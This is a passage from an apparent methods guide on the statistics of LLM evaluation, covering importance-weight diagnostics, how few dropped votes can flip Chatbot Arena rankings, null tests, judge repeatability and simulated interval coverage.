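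A higher *k* means that the evaluator should change how they choose prompts, because more draws from the same plan would improve the estimate very slowly. Capping the largest weights reduces variance but introduces bias. The diagnostic suits weights that vary smoothly from prompt to prompt and means little when there are only two values, as in the example with weights of 10 and 1.

It is better to prevent extreme weights. When Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues favour informative prompts, they still draw a fixed share κ of prompts from the target distribution, so no weight can exceed 1/κ. With κ at 0.2, the largest possible weight is 5, and in a large sample the effective sample size is at least about a fifth of the actual one.

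### Dependence on a few votes

One check is whether dropping a handful of votes would change which system comes first. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) calculated that testing every set of four observations in a sample of 400 would take 33 years at one second per analysis. They introduced a fast approximation for economic studies, which Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) adapted to Bradley-Terry scores in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*.

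The method fits the scores once and estimates how much the gap between two systems would change without each vote. For two systems compared *n* times, dropping one vote changes the leader's log-odds by about

(*p* − *y*) / [*n* *p*(1 − *p*)],

where *p* is the leader's predicted win probability and *y* is 1 if it won that vote and 0 if it lost. With more systems, a matrix takes the place of the denominator. Upsets matter most. A loss by a system with a 95% chance of winning has 19 times the effect of a win. The method then removes the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, refits the scores and checks whether the order has changed. For about 50,000 votes this takes less than three minutes on a laptop.

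| Data | Source of verdicts | Votes dropped to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | game results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | visitors | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | visitors | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
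| MT-bench | AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The Chatbot Arena data come from an old public release in which two versions of GPT-4 ranked first and second. In the two dropped votes, the second-ranked version lost to much weaker models, Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B. GPT-5.1 preferred the GPT-4 version's answer both times, so the votes may have been careless or simply unusual.

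Huang and colleagues think MT-bench was more robust because it uses expert raters and 80 carefully designed questions. Expert raters can't be the whole explanation, since the version with an AI judge was also fairly robust. MT-bench also has only six models. The size of the lead matters a lot too. When the team removed the second-placed model from the Arena data, changing the leader took 38 votes instead of 2.

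### What the dropping method can miss

Any reversal the method reports is real, because the last step refits the scores without the dropped votes. But the method can miss reversals, because it adds up the effects of dropping single votes, and dropping several together can have a larger effect than that sum. Finding none therefore doesn't prove that a ranking is robust.

Suppose a system has 18 wins and 2 losses against a rival, a lead of 382 points. Dropping both losses would leave a perfect record and an infinite lead, but the one-step approximation predicts a lead of only 555 points. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) describes similar failures in linear models. Removing the most influential observation, refitting and repeating takes longer but can find sets that the one-step approximation misses.

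For the same reason, the counts in the table are upper limits, and another search may find a smaller set or fail to find one as small. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, needed 5 votes on the same Chatbot Arena data. On WebDev Arena they needed 179, while Huang and colleagues had needed 18. Different treatment of ties may explain part of that gap. Both teams needed 92 on MT-bench. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also reversed votes, and three reversals were enough on Chatbot Arena.

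### Is worst-case dropping a fair test?

Dropping a small share of the votes can reverse a statistically significant result. Suppose A beats B by 502,000 votes to 498,000. If each vote were a fair coin toss, the standard deviation of A's total would be 500, so A's total is 4 standard deviations above half and the p-value is about 0.00006. Yet dropping 4,001 of A's wins, just over 0.4% of the votes, puts B ahead. In the running example, the result is not significant, but reversing it requires dropping 33 of the 400 votes, or about 8%.

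For two systems, the share of votes that must be dropped to reverse the result is the lead as a share of all votes. It equals *z*/√*n*, so for a given level of significance it shrinks as the sample grows. If A's true win rate is 50.2%, dropping about 0.4% of the votes could reverse the result even with a billion votes. Broderick and colleagues found more generally that sensitivity to dropping data depends on the size of an effect relative to the noise in individual observations. This sensitivity does not disappear in large samples, and it can occur even when the model is correct.

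An obvious objection to this method is that it chooses which votes to drop by their outcome, and votes aren't lost that way in practice. When Huang and colleagues instead dropped 1% of votes at random, the leader stayed the same in all 100 trials on every dataset except the human Chatbot Arena votes, where it stayed the same in 77.

That exception also shows how close the top two Arena models were. Dropping 1% of votes at random typically shifts a score difference by about a tenth of its standard error. If that was enough to change the leader in 23 of 100 trials, the lead was probably less than a tenth of a standard error. An ordinary confidence interval for the difference would have shown that the data could not separate the two models, so the two votes broke what was in effect a tie.

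Confidence intervals don't completely remove the sensitivity. Under Arena's former rule, which let models share first place if their intervals overlapped, dropping 29 votes changed the set of leaders. Any rule with a sharp threshold will have borderline cases. Oyarhoseini and colleagues set a harder target, requiring the lower-ranked model to move far enough ahead that the two intervals no longer overlapped. This took 13 times as many changes on average, though in some datasets changing at most 5% of the votes was still enough.

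The most influential of thousands of observations will always look influential, so a fairer test is whether their influence is larger than random sampling would produce. Konrad and Kuschnig (2025) develop this test in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, but their theory covers only linear regression. For a Bradley-Terry ranking, an evaluator could simulate votes from the fitted scores, run the dropping method on each simulated dataset, and check whether the real ranking depends on unusually few votes.

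Worst-case dropping is a reasonable test when votes could be missing or false for reasons connected to their outcome, as on a public website whose ranking companies want to top. It is too severe for a random sample of prompts with a trusted judge. Broderick and colleagues suggest treating results that fail the test as less likely to hold in a slightly different population, rather than discarding them.

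In either case, the votes that the method picks out are worth reading. According to *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026), such sets can reveal duplicated records, contamination or dependence on one subgroup. If the votes are faulty, the evaluator should clean the whole dataset by a rule that does not depend on who won, then refit the scores, because deleting only the votes that the method found would bias the result.

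### Comparing a system with itself

A null test runs the whole comparison on two copies of the same system, so any difference it finds is an error. In a test with 400 comparisons, the first copy should win between 45% and 55% of them in about 95% of such tests. A result of 60% would point to a fault that more data can't fix, such as always showing the first copy's answer on the left.

One null test can reveal a large fault, but checking the error rate takes many such tests. Kaplan ran them on an instrument that measures whether a model's behaviour has drifted after further training. Each of 40 versions of the tested models answered every question twice. The 95% interval for the difference between the two sets of answers should exclude zero for about 2 of the 40 versions. It did so for 2 versions on questions about self-interest, 1 on acceptance of human oversight and none on harmful requests.

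These results are reassuring but not conclusive. If the true error rate were 10% instead of 5%, there would still be a 22% chance of 2 or fewer false alarms in 40 tests.

A null test also has to repeat everything that could differ in the real comparison. Kaplan found that readings of an unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, which two samples from the same server could not have shown. Even a thorough null test cannot detect some biases, because they cancel when a system is compared with itself. For example, a judge that favours long answers will treat two copies of one system equally but favour the wordier of two different systems.

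A pipeline that always reports "no difference" would pass every null test, so an evaluator also needs a case with a known difference. Kaplan trained one model on harmful medical advice and another on correct advice to the same questions. The instrument measured a 12-point drop in the share of acceptable answers on self-interest, with an interval from 8 to 17 points.

### Repeating the judge's verdicts

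An evaluator can measure a judge's inconsistency by asking it to judge the same answers again. Kaplan's AI judge gave the same label on 98.5% of 600 replies. If a judge prefers A with probability *p* on some item, two independent verdicts differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is twice the variance of one verdict. Half the disagreement rate is therefore the variance due to the judge's inconsistency.

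If the judge in the running example gives a different verdict when asked again on 60 of the 400 prompts, or 15%, inconsistency accounts for 0.075 of the total variance of 0.248. Unlimited repeats would remove that part and lower the standard error from 2.5 points to 2.1.

Repeated verdicts tend to disagree mostly on close calls. In *JEV versus LLMs*, swapping the order of the two texts changed the winner on 37% of pairs where JEV gave its choice a probability below 50%, but on none of the 12,103 pairs where that probability was above 95%. An evaluator could repeat only the uncertain verdicts, provided that a small random sample of the confident ones is also repeated and proves stable.

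Perfect agreement between an AI judge's repeated verdicts can be a warning sign. Many programs store the judge's replies and reuse them when they receive the same request, so the second verdict may be a copy of the first.

### Simulating the confidence intervals

An evaluator can check the coverage of a 95% interval by choosing a true win rate, simulating a few thousand datasets with the same structure as the real one, and counting how often the interval contains the chosen rate. With 2,000 datasets, the measured coverage is accurate to about one percentage point.

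In a simulation of the earlier example, with four judgements on each of 100 prompts and a correlation of 0.2, the ordinary interval would cover the truth only about 88% of the time. Collecting more prompts would leave coverage at about 88%, because the interval would shrink along with the error. Correcting the coverage requires a different formula, such as the clustered standard error.

The simulation should include every step of the real analysis. Arawjo tested the evalstats package's main function from start to finish as well as its separate methods, because methods that work in isolation can fail in combination. If the software chooses the test based on the data, or reports only the winner's interval, the simulation has to do the same.

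A simulation can reveal only the problems that the evaluator builds into it. If the artificial judgements are independent, the ordinary interval will pass the check even if the real ones are strongly correlated. The evaluator should therefore estimate the correlation from the real data and run the simulation at that value and some higher ones. If coverage falls well short of 95% at plausible values and no available formula restores it, the evaluator should report the observed counts without giving an interval or naming a winner.
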